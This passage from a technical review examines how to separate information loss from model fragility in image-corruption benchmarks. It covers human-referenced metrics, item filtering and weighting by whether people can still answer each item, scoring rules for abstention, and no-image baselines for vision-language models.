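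For Gaussian noise, almost all ImageNet-C images have a visual change of at least 0.5. The benchmark's average for that corruption therefore comes almost entirely from the more damaged half of the range, where information loss is more likely. This reverses the order of some pairs of models.

For defocus blur, however, ImageNet-C's images stop at a visual change of about 0.8, while people in the experiment by Hu and colleagues recognised cars as well as in the original images up to 0.98. If the task were only to decide whether a picture shows a car, ImageNet-C's defocus blur would probably make few items unanswerable. But the benchmark's task is to choose among 1,000 classes, which takes finer detail, so the same images may well lack the information needed to choose correctly.

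### The same visual change, a different difficulty

VIF measures how much of the picture is left, regardless of the question. A blurred street photograph has the same visual change whether the question is if there is a bus or what number is on it. On a test that mixed these two kinds of question, a single human curve would average questions that everyone can answer with questions that no one can, so a researcher would need a separate curve for each kind.

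Even for a single question, the same amount of visual change can be harder to cope with in one corruption than in another. For recognising cars, Hu and colleagues found limits from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. HMRI partly allows for this because it compares people and models on the same corruption at the same visual change. But the scale still determines how much weight each part of the range gets. In the worked example, people's accuracy collapses at 0.8. If another quality measure placed that collapse at 0.5, the same answers would give an HMRI of 0.833 instead of 0.795 and an MRSI of 0.091 instead of 0.031. Shen and colleagues chose VIF because it agrees well with human opinions of image quality, and they recommend trying other measures.

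Xu and colleagues reanalyse the human data from Geirhos and colleagues, using human accuracy to measure how hard each distortion is. They convert each accuracy $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, subtract the average for undistorted images from the average for distorted ones, and divide by the standard deviation for the undistorted images. On this scale, one setting of blur, one of high-pass filtering and one of eidolon distortion are about equally hard, although they look very different. The scale reflects the task and suits their purpose of comparing people's and models' errors at matched difficulty. But every new condition needs its own human experiment, whereas a computer can calculate VIF for any pair of images.

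VIF also restricts the method to corruptions that locally weaken the image or add noise to it, which excludes rotation, shifting and resizing. Some of these need a different rule anyway. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues) distinguishes outputs that should stay the same from outputs that should change along with the image. If an object moves left, a detector should move its box left and keep the label. Reversible changes such as rotation need no human data. Cropping removes information, but this method can't measure its effect.

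### The effect of a short look

Both studies gave people only 200 milliseconds per image, and a short look lowers people's accuracy more when the image is poor. *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time* (Kwon, Liu and Chien, 2016) measured how long people had to see a letter or a famous face to name it correctly 80% of the time. Blur significantly increased that time. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports a similar effect for minimal images, which are small fragments that are only just recognisable. Recognition improved as viewing time increased from 200 milliseconds to two seconds, and improved again when viewing time was unlimited. Showing a noise pattern after the image, as Shen and colleagues also did, reduced recognition most at 200 milliseconds.

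A fifth of a second is nearly enough time for people to recognize clear pictures. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) found people close to their maximum accuracy at 267 milliseconds, with eight easy categories and carefully checked labels. The time limit therefore probably lowers the human curve most at high levels of visual change. This makes images look less readable than they are and models look better by comparison. In the worked example, if a longer look raised people's accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 at visual change levels above 0.8, HMRI would fall from 0.795 to 0.762 and MRSI would fall to zero.

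The effect can be much larger with shorter displays. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, people identified objects in full images with 71% accuracy after 50 milliseconds and 94% with unlimited time. The best model scored 70%, which was 1 point below people in the first comparison and 24 points below in the second.

Wrong labels lower the human curve too. Klein and colleagues re-examined the uncorrupted photographs from earlier experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. People had misclassified 788 of these at least once, and at least 74 of those had ambiguous labels, for example because more than one answer was defensible. Shen and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs, so some of the errors in their human curve may have the same cause. A network trained on ImageNet can learn its labellers' habits and so be marked correct on pictures where a sensible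 person is marked wrong.

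## How can items be filtered or weighted by whether they can still be answered?

Researchers can find out which questions a corruption has made unanswerable by showing people each corrupted image with its question. They need results for each item, because human accuracy averaged over a whole test doesn't identify the unanswerable ones. They can then score models only on the items that people still answer correctly, or give those items more weight. Few benchmarks do this; most check their questions on the clean images. Some choose items by how models react to the corruption, which can make unanswerable questions a bigger problem.

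### Asking people about each corrupted item

Annotators should see only the corrupted image and the question, with the same answer options as the model plus "cannot tell". They should not see the clean image or a less corrupted version first, because someone who has read a bus number in a sharp picture may recognise it in a blurred one. The researcher compares the annotators' answers with the label from the clean image and keeps the item if enough of them match, for example four out of five. A second group answers the same questions about the clean images, which exposes wrong labels and questions that nobody could answer even without the corruption.

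Removing items also changes the clean score, so the researcher has to recompute it on the items that remain. Items that can still be answered under heavy blur tend to be easy ones. Suppose a model scores 88% on all the clean images, 94% on the clean versions of the images that pass the filter, and 85% on their corrupted versions. The drop on those images is 9 points, but comparing against the full clean set would give only 3. Each corruption and severity leaves a different set of items, so each needs its own clean score.

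The share of items kept should be reported with the result. A 9-point drop on 90% of the items describes the model's behaviour on most of the test, while the same drop on 15% is weak evidence about the rest. Errors on the kept items are almost certainly due to fragility, but the filter doesn't prove that the removed items are unanswerable, since a trained network can sometimes classify images that people can't. Errors on the removed items could therefore come from information loss or fragility.

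The threshold is partly arbitrary, and a small number of annotators makes it unreliable. If five people can see nothing and guess among four options, at least four of them will be right 1.6% of the time. On a yes-or-no question this happens 19% of the time, so such questions need a stricter rule, such as at least nine right answers out of ten, which guessing meets 1.1% of the time. A strict rule also discards good items. If each person has an 80% chance of reading an image correctly, at least four out of five will be right only 74% of the time. Reporting the result at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the choice.

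The number of judgments needed is a more practical obstacle. Sui and colleagues' benchmark, Bench-C, contains 80,655 corrupted items, so five judgments per item would come to about 403,000. A random sample of items is enough, provided the researcher scores the models on the same sample.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

A weight between 0 and 1 avoids the sharp line between items that count and items that don't. For item $i$, let $c_i$ be the share of annotators who give the right answer, $t_i$ the share who choose "cannot tell", and $g_i$ the chance of guessing correctly. Then

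$$h_i = c_i + g_i t_i, \qquad w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h_i-g_i}{1-g_i}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is human accuracy with each "cannot tell" counted as a random guess, so an item gets the same weight on average whether unsure annotators guess or choose "cannot tell". The weight is 1 if everyone is right and 0 if people do no better than chance. A model's weighted accuracy, on clean or corrupted images, is the total weight of the items it gets right divided by the total weight of all items.

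In the following example, ten people answer five questions about a blurred street photograph, each with four options.

| Question | Right | Cannot tell | Wrong | Weight | Model, clean | Model, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of vehicle is it? | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | right | right |
| What colour is it? | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | right | wrong |
| How many people are waiting? | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | right | right |
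| What does the shop behind it sell? | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | wrong | wrong |
| What number is on it? | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.00 | right | wrong |

The same answers give different results depending on the method:

| Method | Share of items counted | Clean score | Blurred score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Keep items at least 70% of people get right | 60% | 100% | 67% | 33 |
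| Keep items at least 80% of people get right | 40% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Weighted | 57% | 88% | 58% | 30 |

Moving the threshold from 70% to 80% removes the question about people waiting and raises the drop from 33 to 50 points. A real test has far more than five items, so one question matters much less, but the choice of threshold can still change the result if many items lie close to it. With weights, a small change in human accuracy changes the score only slightly. But weighted errors are harder to interpret. For example, the model loses a third of a point for missing the shop, although most people missed it too.

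### Right answers from context

Annotators can give the right answer without seeing the thing the question asks about. In a city where most buses are red, many people would answer "red" to a question about a bus's colour before looking at the picture. To measure this, the researcher can give another group the question and options without an image and use their accuracy as $g_i$. If 60% of that group choose red, and 90% of the people who see the blurred bus do, the weight of the colour question falls from 0.87 to 0.75. Models can guess in the same way, so their scores need a separate correction.

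People can also infer the answer from the rest of the picture, such as the bus number from the street. To check for this, researchers can cover the number in the blurred picture with a grey box and ask a new group. If this group does just as well as people who saw the blurred number, the answers are coming from the surroundings. Such answers are legitimate in a test of how well an assistant understands a scene, but a test of reading should give these items little or no weight.

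### Existing answerability labels

*UNK-VQA* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar procedure with different kinds of damage. Guo and colleagues took existing questions about photographs, altered either the image or the question, and asked people whether the question could still be answered. Three of the five alterations change the image, by replacing it with a similar photograph that lacks the relevant object, masking the object, or pasting another part of the picture over it. The other two replace a noun in the question or negate it. More than 4,000 online workers took part. At least three judged each item, and a majority vote decided its label. Workers who found a question unanswerable also gave a reason. Guo and colleagues describe 10,000 items, while a later study reports 99,996 in the full release.

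These alterations don't include blur, noise or compression. Masking removes one object and leaves the rest of the image sharp, whereas blur gradually degrades the whole image. The labels therefore can't show how much blur makes a bus number unreadable, but researchers could use the same annotation method on blurred images.

An "unanswerable" label doesn't always mean that the image lacks information. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) breaks down the reasons for 5,000 unanswerable items from UNK-VQA. Workers marked 34.9% as difficult to understand, 23.4% as requiring higher-level knowledge, 19.2% as having several plausible answers, and only 22.6% as lacking information in the image. Some of the other questions may have been unanswerable before anyone altered them, so annotators need to judge the clean version too.

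Asking only whether people can answer an item would also miss items whose correct answer has changed. Guo and colleagues found that only 35.7% of the altered questions that workers could still answer kept their original answer. Blur changes the correct answer much less often than replacing a photograph does. Still, comparing people's answers with the clean label catches both the items people can't answer and those for which they consistently give a different answer.

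### Can a model supply the labels?

Human judgments are expensive, so a model signal of whether an item is answerable would be useful. Kim and colleagues looked for one in InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, using 10,000 items from UNK-VQA, half of them unanswerable. They tried the model's confidence in its answer, the similarity between image and question, a detector's success at finding the objects named in the question, and the model's internal representations.

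Each signal's score is how often it ranks a random answerable item above a random unanswerable one. Guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect signal would score 1.00. All the signals scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and combining them didn't help. A small neural network trained on the signals reached 0.77 on its training items but only 0.51 on new ones.

Kim and colleagues also covered the part of the image that the question was about and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model was using the relevant part of the image. But the size of the fall did not help distinguish answerable items from unanswerable ones, with a score of 0.50. A model can rely heavily on part of an image even when that part doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

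Filtering by these signals would discard nearly all the items. To keep the share of unanswerable items at or below 30%, a researcher using the model's confidence could retain only 2.85% of the test items. Kim and colleagues tested only one model, and newer ones may give better signals.

The classifier that Vo and colleagues trained wouldn't be enough here either, because it may detect only damage and not whether a question can still be answered. The answerable items in UNK-VQA have been altered too, and in a blurred street scene a viewer may be able to see the bus but not read its number.

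### Checks before and after corruption

Recent corruption benchmarks use carefully checked items, but most of the checking happens before the items are corrupted. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, test how well models reason about text in documents, receipts, charts and tables. They checked by hand that the image supports each of their 812 answers and that nobody could find the answer without reading the text. They describe no further check of individual items after corrupting the images.

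Cheng and colleagues excluded a whole type of corruption, pixelation, because it makes characters unrecognisable and the task "effectively unsolvable". In a trial with six models and 18 corruption types, pixelation did the most harm, and the models lost an average of 46.1% of their clean score. Cheng and colleagues kept glass blur, under which the models lost 44.5%. Without human answers for either corruption, it is hard to know whether the two differ in how many questions they leave answerable.

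A later experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that pixelation is not always so destructive. With medium pixelation and snow applied together, GPT-5.1 still answered 49.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.6% on clean images. Most of the questions it could answer on clean images therefore remained answerable, although the pixelation may have been milder than in the trial. Excluding a corruption type removes these answerable items along with the unanswerable ones, while keeping glass blur may leave unanswerable items in.

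Wan and Wang had annotators check the edited questions but not the corrupted images. They later re-examined 71 failures themselves, chosen because a single wrong answer decided how the question was classified, and found a problem with the input or its eligibility in four. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could see the expected answers during the review. A blurred number is easier to read as 38 when the reviewer knows that 38 is the expected answer.

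Their main analysis has a stronger safeguard. It counts a failure on a blurred image with a misspelled question only if the model had already answered correctly with the same blurred image and the original question. Unless the model guessed, the blurred image contained enough information for it to answer. Of the 540 questions that Qwen2.5-VL passed on clean inputs and with each image or wording change applied alone, 28.7% failed under at least one combination of an image change and a wording change. Information loss probably doesn't explain those failures. However, the safeguard can't identify why a model fails on blur alone, because the analysis excludes questions that the model fails on the blurred image.

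*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to filtering items by answerability. In it, the company DatologyAI cleans up 33 existing datasets. It flags every item that all 27 of its test models get wrong, then uses GPT-5.2 to remove flagged items with a wrong label, an ambiguous question or too little resolution. This removed 42.07% of the questions about spatial relations, mainly because the resolution was too low.

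Here the models' failure on an item only triggers an inspection, so a hard but answerable question can stay in the test. But the judge also sees the correct answer, which may make it too lenient about poor images. Inspection also skips any item that even one model gets right. If 27 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 99.96% of unanswerable items. DatologyAI reduces this risk by removing the answer options where it can, and otherwise by requiring a model to choose correctly in every ordering of the options.

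### Choosing items by how models react

Sui and colleagues instead selected questions for Bench-C to reveal how corruption changes a model's behaviour. They started with 4,000 questions and ran three small models on corrupted versions of the images. They kept the 1,750 questions for which each model changed its answer between severities under at least one corruption. From these they chose 849, favouring questions that had more varied answers and were unlike those already selected.

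Their measure of variation works as follows. If a question has $K$ options and a model chooses option $k$ at a share $\pi_k$ of the five severities, then

$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right)$$

The score is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers become more varied. For a question with four options, some typical patterns give these values:

| Answers over the five severities | $G$ |
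|---|---|
| The same answer every time | 0 |
| Right four times, then wrong once | 0.43 |
| Right three times, then the same wrong answer twice | 0.64 |
| Right twice, then three random guesses | 0.72 on average |
| Five random guesses | 0.80 on average |

A model that guesses because corruption has removed the answer from the image gets a high score, often higher than a model that makes a consistent mistake on a readable image. Without an answerability check, the selection may therefore favour questions that the corruption has made unanswerable. The effect depends on how models respond to unreadable images, because a model that picks the same option every time scores 0, and the selection then excludes the question.

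Some of the results fit this concern. The selection raised the share of questions about web pages, maps and charts, where answers often depend on fine detail, and lowered the share about the general content of a scene. Sui and colleagues also found that, for questions models had got wrong on clean images, stronger corruption slightly improved responses on a measure combining confidence and correctness. They interpret this as instability, but random guessing would have a similar effect, since some wrong answers would become right by luck. Fragile models could also produce both patterns on readable images, so only human answers to the corrupted items would show whether the questions could still be answered.

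Bench-C suits its stated purpose of studying how predictions change, but Sui and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how common failures are in general. Reading its scores as fragility is risky. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, loses 11.5 points from a clean accuracy of 66.7%, and part of that loss may have been unavoidable. Applying the human filter to the 849 questions would give a useful set of items that are readable to people but difficult for models.

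Removing the questions that a model fails would be circular and would hide the model's fragility. The labels used by Vo and colleagues would also hide it. Researchers must therefore exclude the model under test from the observers who decide what is answerable, and must use the same items for every model they compare.

A model's own failures are a suitable basis for deciding when that model should decline to answer. In dish recognition, *Lost in Contrast* (2026) labels a photograph for abstention if the model doesn't rank the correct dish first and also fails in ten separate attempts. For photographs taken by blind people, it uses human labels of whether a question is answerable, and only these human labels can help to measure information loss.

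Observing how a model reacts to further damage doesn't solve the problem either. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) designed three measures, one each for problems with the image, the language, and the connection between the two. When they deliberately introduced each kind of problem, the matching measure changed the most in only 18 of 48 tests.

### Credit for abstaining

Filtering also removes the items on which a model should abstain. This is reasonable for measuring fragility, but the filtered score doesn't measure whether the model guesses on those items instead. The unanswerable items should therefore stay in the test but be scored by a different rule.

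In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus 78 questions about photographs, adding noise, blur or JPEG compression at five severities. For most questions, they also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but confidence did not fall to match. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named the tag on its ear in the clean photograph, with 95% confidence. With moderate noise, it replied that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

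One question in the study is unanswerable even on the clean photograph. It asks how many bamboo trees there are, but the trunks are out of view and several of the visible branches could belong to one tree. It was one of 13 counting questions, and each model received each question 16 times, once with the clean image and 15 times with corrupted versions. Across all 13 questions, GPT-4V refused to answer nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never. Even if every refusal was for the bamboo question, GPT-4V would still have given a number for it seven times, Gemini 14 times and Claude all 16 times.

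Borszukovszki and colleagues note that some questions become impossible to answer when the images are heavily distorted, but they don't identify which ones. Their results therefore combine overconfidence on readable images with overconfidence on unreadable ones. They count refusals as neither right nor wrong, so a justified refusal doesn't lower a model's accuracy. But each model is then graded only on the questions it answers, and it can raise its accuracy by refusing difficult but readable items.

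With answerability labels, a scoring rule can distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones:

| | Right answer | "Cannot tell" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable item | 1 | 0 | $-\lambda$ |
| Unanswerable item | $-\lambda$ | 1 | $-\lambda$ |

On an unanswerable item, an answer that happens to match the clean label is penalized as much as any other, because the model could only have guessed it. With $K$ options, a penalty of $\lambda = 1/(K-1)$ gives random guessing on answerable items an average score of zero. A larger penalty suits uses where mistakes are serious. If $\lambda$ is 3, attempting an answerable item is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% sure of its answer. For items that only some people can answer, the researcher can add the two rows together after multiplying the first by $w_i$ and the second by $1-w_i$.

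Suppose a test has 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable items with four options each, so $\lambda$ is 1/3. Model X answers everything and gets 50 of the answerable items right, plus 10 of the unanswerable ones by luck. Model Y gets 48 answerable items right and 4 wrong, and abstains on 8. It abstains on 28 of the unanswerable items and guesses on the other 12, matching the label on 3. Model Z always abstains.

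| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy when it answers | Points on answerable items | Points on unanswerable items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 46.7 | −13.3 | 33.3 |
| Y | 51% | 80% | 46.7 | 24.0 | 70.7 |
| Z | 0% | none | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Ordinary accuracy ranks X above Y, even though X never abstains when it can't identify what is in an image. The new rule ranks Y above X. But it also ranks Z, which is useless, above X, because 40% of the items reward abstention. Results should therefore show the points from those items separately from the points on the rest, alongside the score on clean images, where Z gets zero.

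*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tests five small vision-language models on images with increasingly thick fog or murky water, and includes the answer option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". One model, Smol-2.2B, behaved much like Z, choosing this option for 96% of the questions about clear images. The other four abstained more as their accuracy fell, but the option's wording also affected abstention. At a visibility of 7.8 metres in fog, Qwen-2B abstained on 85% of questions with this wording and on only 53% when the option read "I don't know". Comparing models on abstention therefore requires identical wording, and trying a second wording shows how much the result depends on it.

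When models write their own answers, the researcher also has to define what counts as abstaining. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks questions about physics in videos, counts a hesitant reply as an answer if it commits to one, as "it appears to go left" does. It counts "neither" as abstaining when a question has two possible answers.

A model might also earn credit by recognising the type of item instead of judging whether it can answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that in two existing benchmarks, MM-UPD and TUBench, the text or the image alone was often enough to predict which items were unanswerable. In a corruption benchmark, the obvious clue is the damage. If every heavily blurred item is unanswerable, a model can get full marks by abstaining whenever it detects blur. The test should therefore include both answerable and unanswerable questions about the same blurred photograph,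 so that the model has to say whether there is a bus but abstain when asked for the bus's number.

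## How much of the score on a corrupted image comes without the image?

A vision-language model that can't read a blurred bus number has to guess unless it abstains. Its guess is often better than chance because the question and answer options contain clues. For example, if the question names a city where the buses are red, the model can guess a bus's colour without seeing it. When a corruption destroys the image, the score therefore falls only to what the model can get from the text. Researchers can measure this no-image baseline by asking the same questions without the images.

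The score without images can be high. Saxena and colleagues' results imply that Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, gets 42.0% of MMBench questions right without images, compared with 90.2% with clean ones. Its rPC would therefore be 47% even if the corruption erased every image. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions, the model scores 35.2% with images and 23.8% without, so its rPC without images would be 68%.

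### Subtracting random guesses

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChEF*, a framework for evaluating vision-language models, made an early correction for guessing. They count only accuracy above the level of random choice. If $A_{\text{rand}}$ is that level, their score is

$$\text{RRM} = \frac{A_{\text{corr}}-A_{\text{rand}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{rand}}}$$

RRM stands for Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice. It is 1 if the model keeps its clean accuracy and 0 if it falls to chance.

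But chance is too low a baseline for a model that can answer some questions from the text alone. Shi and colleagues put random choice on MMBench at 27.57%, while Qwen3-VL-8B gets 42.0% without images. By their formula, the model would still score 0.23 with no image.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Saxena and colleagues use each model's own no-image accuracy, $A_{\varnothing}$, instead of chance. They call the difference between this and the clean accuracy the visual gain (VG), and divide the drop under corruption by it to get the relative corruption error (RCE):

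$$\text{VG} = A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\varnothing} \qquad\qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}}}{\text{VG}}\times 100\%$$

An RCE of 0% means the corruption did not lower the model's score. At 100%, the model does no better than it would without the image, and above 100% it does worse. Despite the similar name, RCE differs from relative mCE, which uses a reference model.

The most damaging setting for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench is the strongest form of a corruption called "upsample", which lowers accuracy by 30.2 points, from 90.2% to 60.0%. The model's visual gain is 48.2 points, so its RCE is 30.2/48.2, or 63%. It therefore loses nearly two thirds of the benefit it got from the images, even though it keeps 67% of its clean score (its rPC).

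RCE removes the effect of guessing but not of information loss. Suppose a corruption makes a random 40% of the items unanswerable, and two models answer the rest as well as before. The two models differ only in how well they guess without an image.

| | Clean score | No-image score | Corrupted score | rPC | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guesser | 90% | 40% | 70% | 78% | 40% |
| Poor guesser | 90% | 20% | 62% | 69% | 40% |

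The good guesser looks more robust by rPC. RCE correctly gives both models the same score, but that score is 40% even though neither model is fragile. In this simple case, RCE equals the share of items that the corruption made unanswerable.

### Results for nine models

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from four families on 49 kinds of image change, including blur, noise, weather, compression, covered areas, colour changes, geometric distortions and text printed over the picture. They applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the image, in a single form, which makes 133 settings. Each model also answered every question with the clean image and without any image. To limit the number of runs, they sampled a fifth of the questions from each dataset, 869 from MMBench and 532 from the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro.

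The main results cover the nine models that answered directly with a letter. Each no-image score in this table is the clean score minus the visual gain. The RCE is the average over all 133 settings.

| Model | MMBench clean | No image | Mean RCE | MMMU-Pro clean | No image | Mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 40.2 | 3.9% | 31.5 | 24.4 | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 5.2% | 35.2 | 23.8 | 4.7% |
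| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 3.5% | 40.7 | 23.7 | 12.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 41.4 | 7.7% | 37.3 | 25.0 | 11.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 38.3 | 6.5% | 41.0 | 26.8 | 16.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 42.1 | 6.0% | 42.0 | 26.9 | 5.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 44.9 | 5.5% | 31.8 | 19.8 | 4.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 40.0 | 4.4% | 31.2 | 23.8 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 41.2 | 6.4% | 33.0 | 22.2 | 24.2% |

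Most corruption settings lower scores only slightly, but a few lower them a lot, which the averages hide. On MMBench, JPEG compression at quality 20 lowers the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points on average, while the strongest elastic distortion, which bends the image irregularly, lowers them by 25.3. Mean RCE also ranks the models differently from mCE. A later version of the study by Saxena and colleagues covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, and again reports drops of up to 34 points.

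Visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The no-image scores suggest that the text helps about equally on both. They average about 41% on MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro, each roughly 14 points above chance if chance is 27.57% and 10%, respectively. The gain on MMMU-Pro is small mainly because the models can't answer most of its questions even with a clean image, rather than because MMMU-Pro lets them fall back more on what they know from language, as Saxena and colleagues conclude.

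A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering supports this. It scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, while the direct version scores 35.2%. Under the strongest upsampling, the reasoning version loses 23.1 points and the direct version loses 8.9. The 23.1-point loss is twice the direct version's entire visual gain. The images contain plenty of useful information, but the direct version can use little of it. Visual gain therefore depends on the model and how it answers, as well as on the questions.

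Careful question writing can bring the no-image baseline close to zero. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of a set of questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Guessing from the text can barely inflate rPC when the baseline is this low.

The no-image baseline should also be kept separate from the corruptions it helps to interpret. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) includes complete removal of the image in a suite of 20 corruptions, alongside blur and noise, and describes the suite as preserving the meaning of the task. Removing the image can't preserve that meaning, although blur may. Averaging the no-image condition with the others would penalize the models that depend most on the image.

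### When the gain is small

Dividing by a small visual gain magnifies small changes. Judging by its RCE and visual gain, Gemma-3-12B loses about 2.8 points on average on MMBench and 2.6 on MMMU-Pro, but its mean RCE is 6.4% on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro.

The small number of questions makes the ratio even less stable. No whole number of right answers out of 532 rounds to the 31.5% that Qwen3-VL-4B scores on clean MMMU-Pro images, but all nine models' clean scores and visual gains fit a sample of 324, so the direct-answer results probably cover that many questions. If so, Qwen3-VL-4B got 102 questions right with the images and 79 without, and its visual gain of 7.1 points is a difference of 23 questions. Each additional wrong answer raises its RCE by more than four percentage points.

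For this model, the strongest upsampling and the strongest elastic distortion both have an RCE above 100%, which Saxena and colleagues take as a sign of "truly adversarial corruptions". Each lowers the model's score by 7.4 points, or 24 questions, which is one question more than the visual gain.

The gain is also uncertain. If Qwen3-VL-4B got 60 questions right only with the image and 37 right only without it, the difference would still be 23, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 42 questions. At the lower end, a loss of 24 questions would mean an RCE of 600%.

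Qwen3-VL-4B's mean RCE on MMMU-Pro is −6.8%, which means that it scores higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, on average. Saxena and colleagues see this as confirmation that the model hardly relies on the images. But 6.8% of a 7.1-point gain is half a point, or one to two questions. The model beat its clean score in 74.4% of the settings, but this may not be a consistent effect, because all these comparisons use the same clean score. If a few borderline answers happened to come out wrong on the clean images, most of the mild corruptions would appear to help.

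RRM has the same weakness. Kosmos-2, one of the models Shi and colleagues tested, scored 34.60% on a set of science questions where random choice would get 35.80%. With that clean score, the denominator of RRM would be negative, and a larger drop under corruption would give a higher robustness score. A researcher who reports either ratio should therefore also give the drop in points, the gain and the number of questions.

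### What an RCE of 100% means

An RCE of 100% shows that the image no longer helps this model on average, but the pixels may still contain the information needed to answer. Treating the score as proof that this information is gone would again make the threshold depend on the model being tested.

An RCE below 100% is more informative if the difference is too large to be chance. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 60.0% on MMBench under the strongest upsampling and 42.0% without images, so the corrupted images still contain some information about the answers.

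The no-image baseline also only estimates how the model guesses when it sees a ruined picture. A heavily blurred image may still reveal that the scene is a street, or it may mislead the model into a worse guess than it would make from the text alone. Some models may also refuse to answer when the image is missing. Saxena and colleagues mark a response as correct only if it gives the right letter, so a refusal would lower the baseline and increase the apparent visual gain.

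### Flips and inversion as controls

The benchmark includes several reversible changes, which can serve as controls for the corruptions that remove information.

| Change | Drop on MMBench | Drop on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |

On MMBench, a vertical flip does more harm on average than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions do at their highest severity. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models have strong priors about image orientation.

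But flips can change the right answer to questions about position, as inversion does for questions about colour. A vertical flip swaps above and below, and a horizontal flip swaps left and right, but the labels stay the same. The 10.3 and 10.1 points are therefore upper estimates of fragility.

Checking the labels would not take long. Under the vertical flip, models went from right to wrong on an average of 12.4% of the MMBench questions, or about a hundred each. A researcher could read these questions, correct the labels of those about position, and score the model again.

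The drop in score on greyscale images gives a rough estimate of how many labels inversion changes. Greyscale removes all colour but lowers the average MMBench score by only 3.2 points. If that whole loss comes from questions about colour, and the models guess these as well as they guess other questions without an image, colour questions make up about 7% of the test. Under inversion, a model that names the colours it sees would get nearly all of them wrong, which would lower its score by about 6 points. That leaves about 4 of the 10.1 points lost under inversion as fragility. Inversion could also change a few other answers, for example by making a daytime scene look like night.

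Dividing by visual gain also changes the comparison between the two datasets. Saxena and colleagues conclude from the drops in points that flips harm perception far more than reasoning. But the vertical flip removes about 22% of the average visual gain on MMBench and about 35% on MMMU-Pro, so relative to what the images contribute, it does more harm on the reasoning questions.

### What does "upsample" do to the image?

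The largest drops in the benchmark, of up to 33.9 points, come from upsampling. Saxena and colleagues attribute them to fragility and suggest that interpolation, which fills in the new pixels when an image is enlarged, disturbs the small patches that the models process. In their later version, they list resizing among the mild changes that can do more harm than dramatic ones.

Enlarging an image loses nothing if the program keeps the whole result, but most of the scene disappears if it crops the result to the original size. The appendix gives the scale factors as 1.5, 3 and 6, with the note "interpolation", but doesn't specify whether the program crops. The next table shows how much of the picture would remain after cropping, beside the average drop on MMBench for the nine models.

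| Scale factor | Part of the picture left if cropped | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 11% | 15.7 |
| 6 | 3% | 30.7 |

The results for Gemma-3-12B make it seem likely that the enlarged pictures were cropped. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model's image encoder takes square inputs of 896 by 896 pixels, and every picture is resized to fit. Without cropping, an enlarged picture would be shrunk back to that size, so the model should receive nearly the same input as before. Yet its accuracy falls by 32.1 points. Its accuracy falls by only 8.8 points when pictures are shrunk to 15% of their size, which discards about 98% of the pixels if the factor applies to each side.

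This evidence is indirect. Gemma 3 has an optional step that divides large or elongated images into several crops, and enlarging a picture might trigger it, but those crops together cover the whole image, so none of the scene would be lost. The benchmark's code, which Saxena and colleagues say they will release, would show whether the benchmark program itself crops the images. If it does, much of the 34-point drop may be information loss, because a question about a bus at the edge of the picture can't be answered from the middle 3%.

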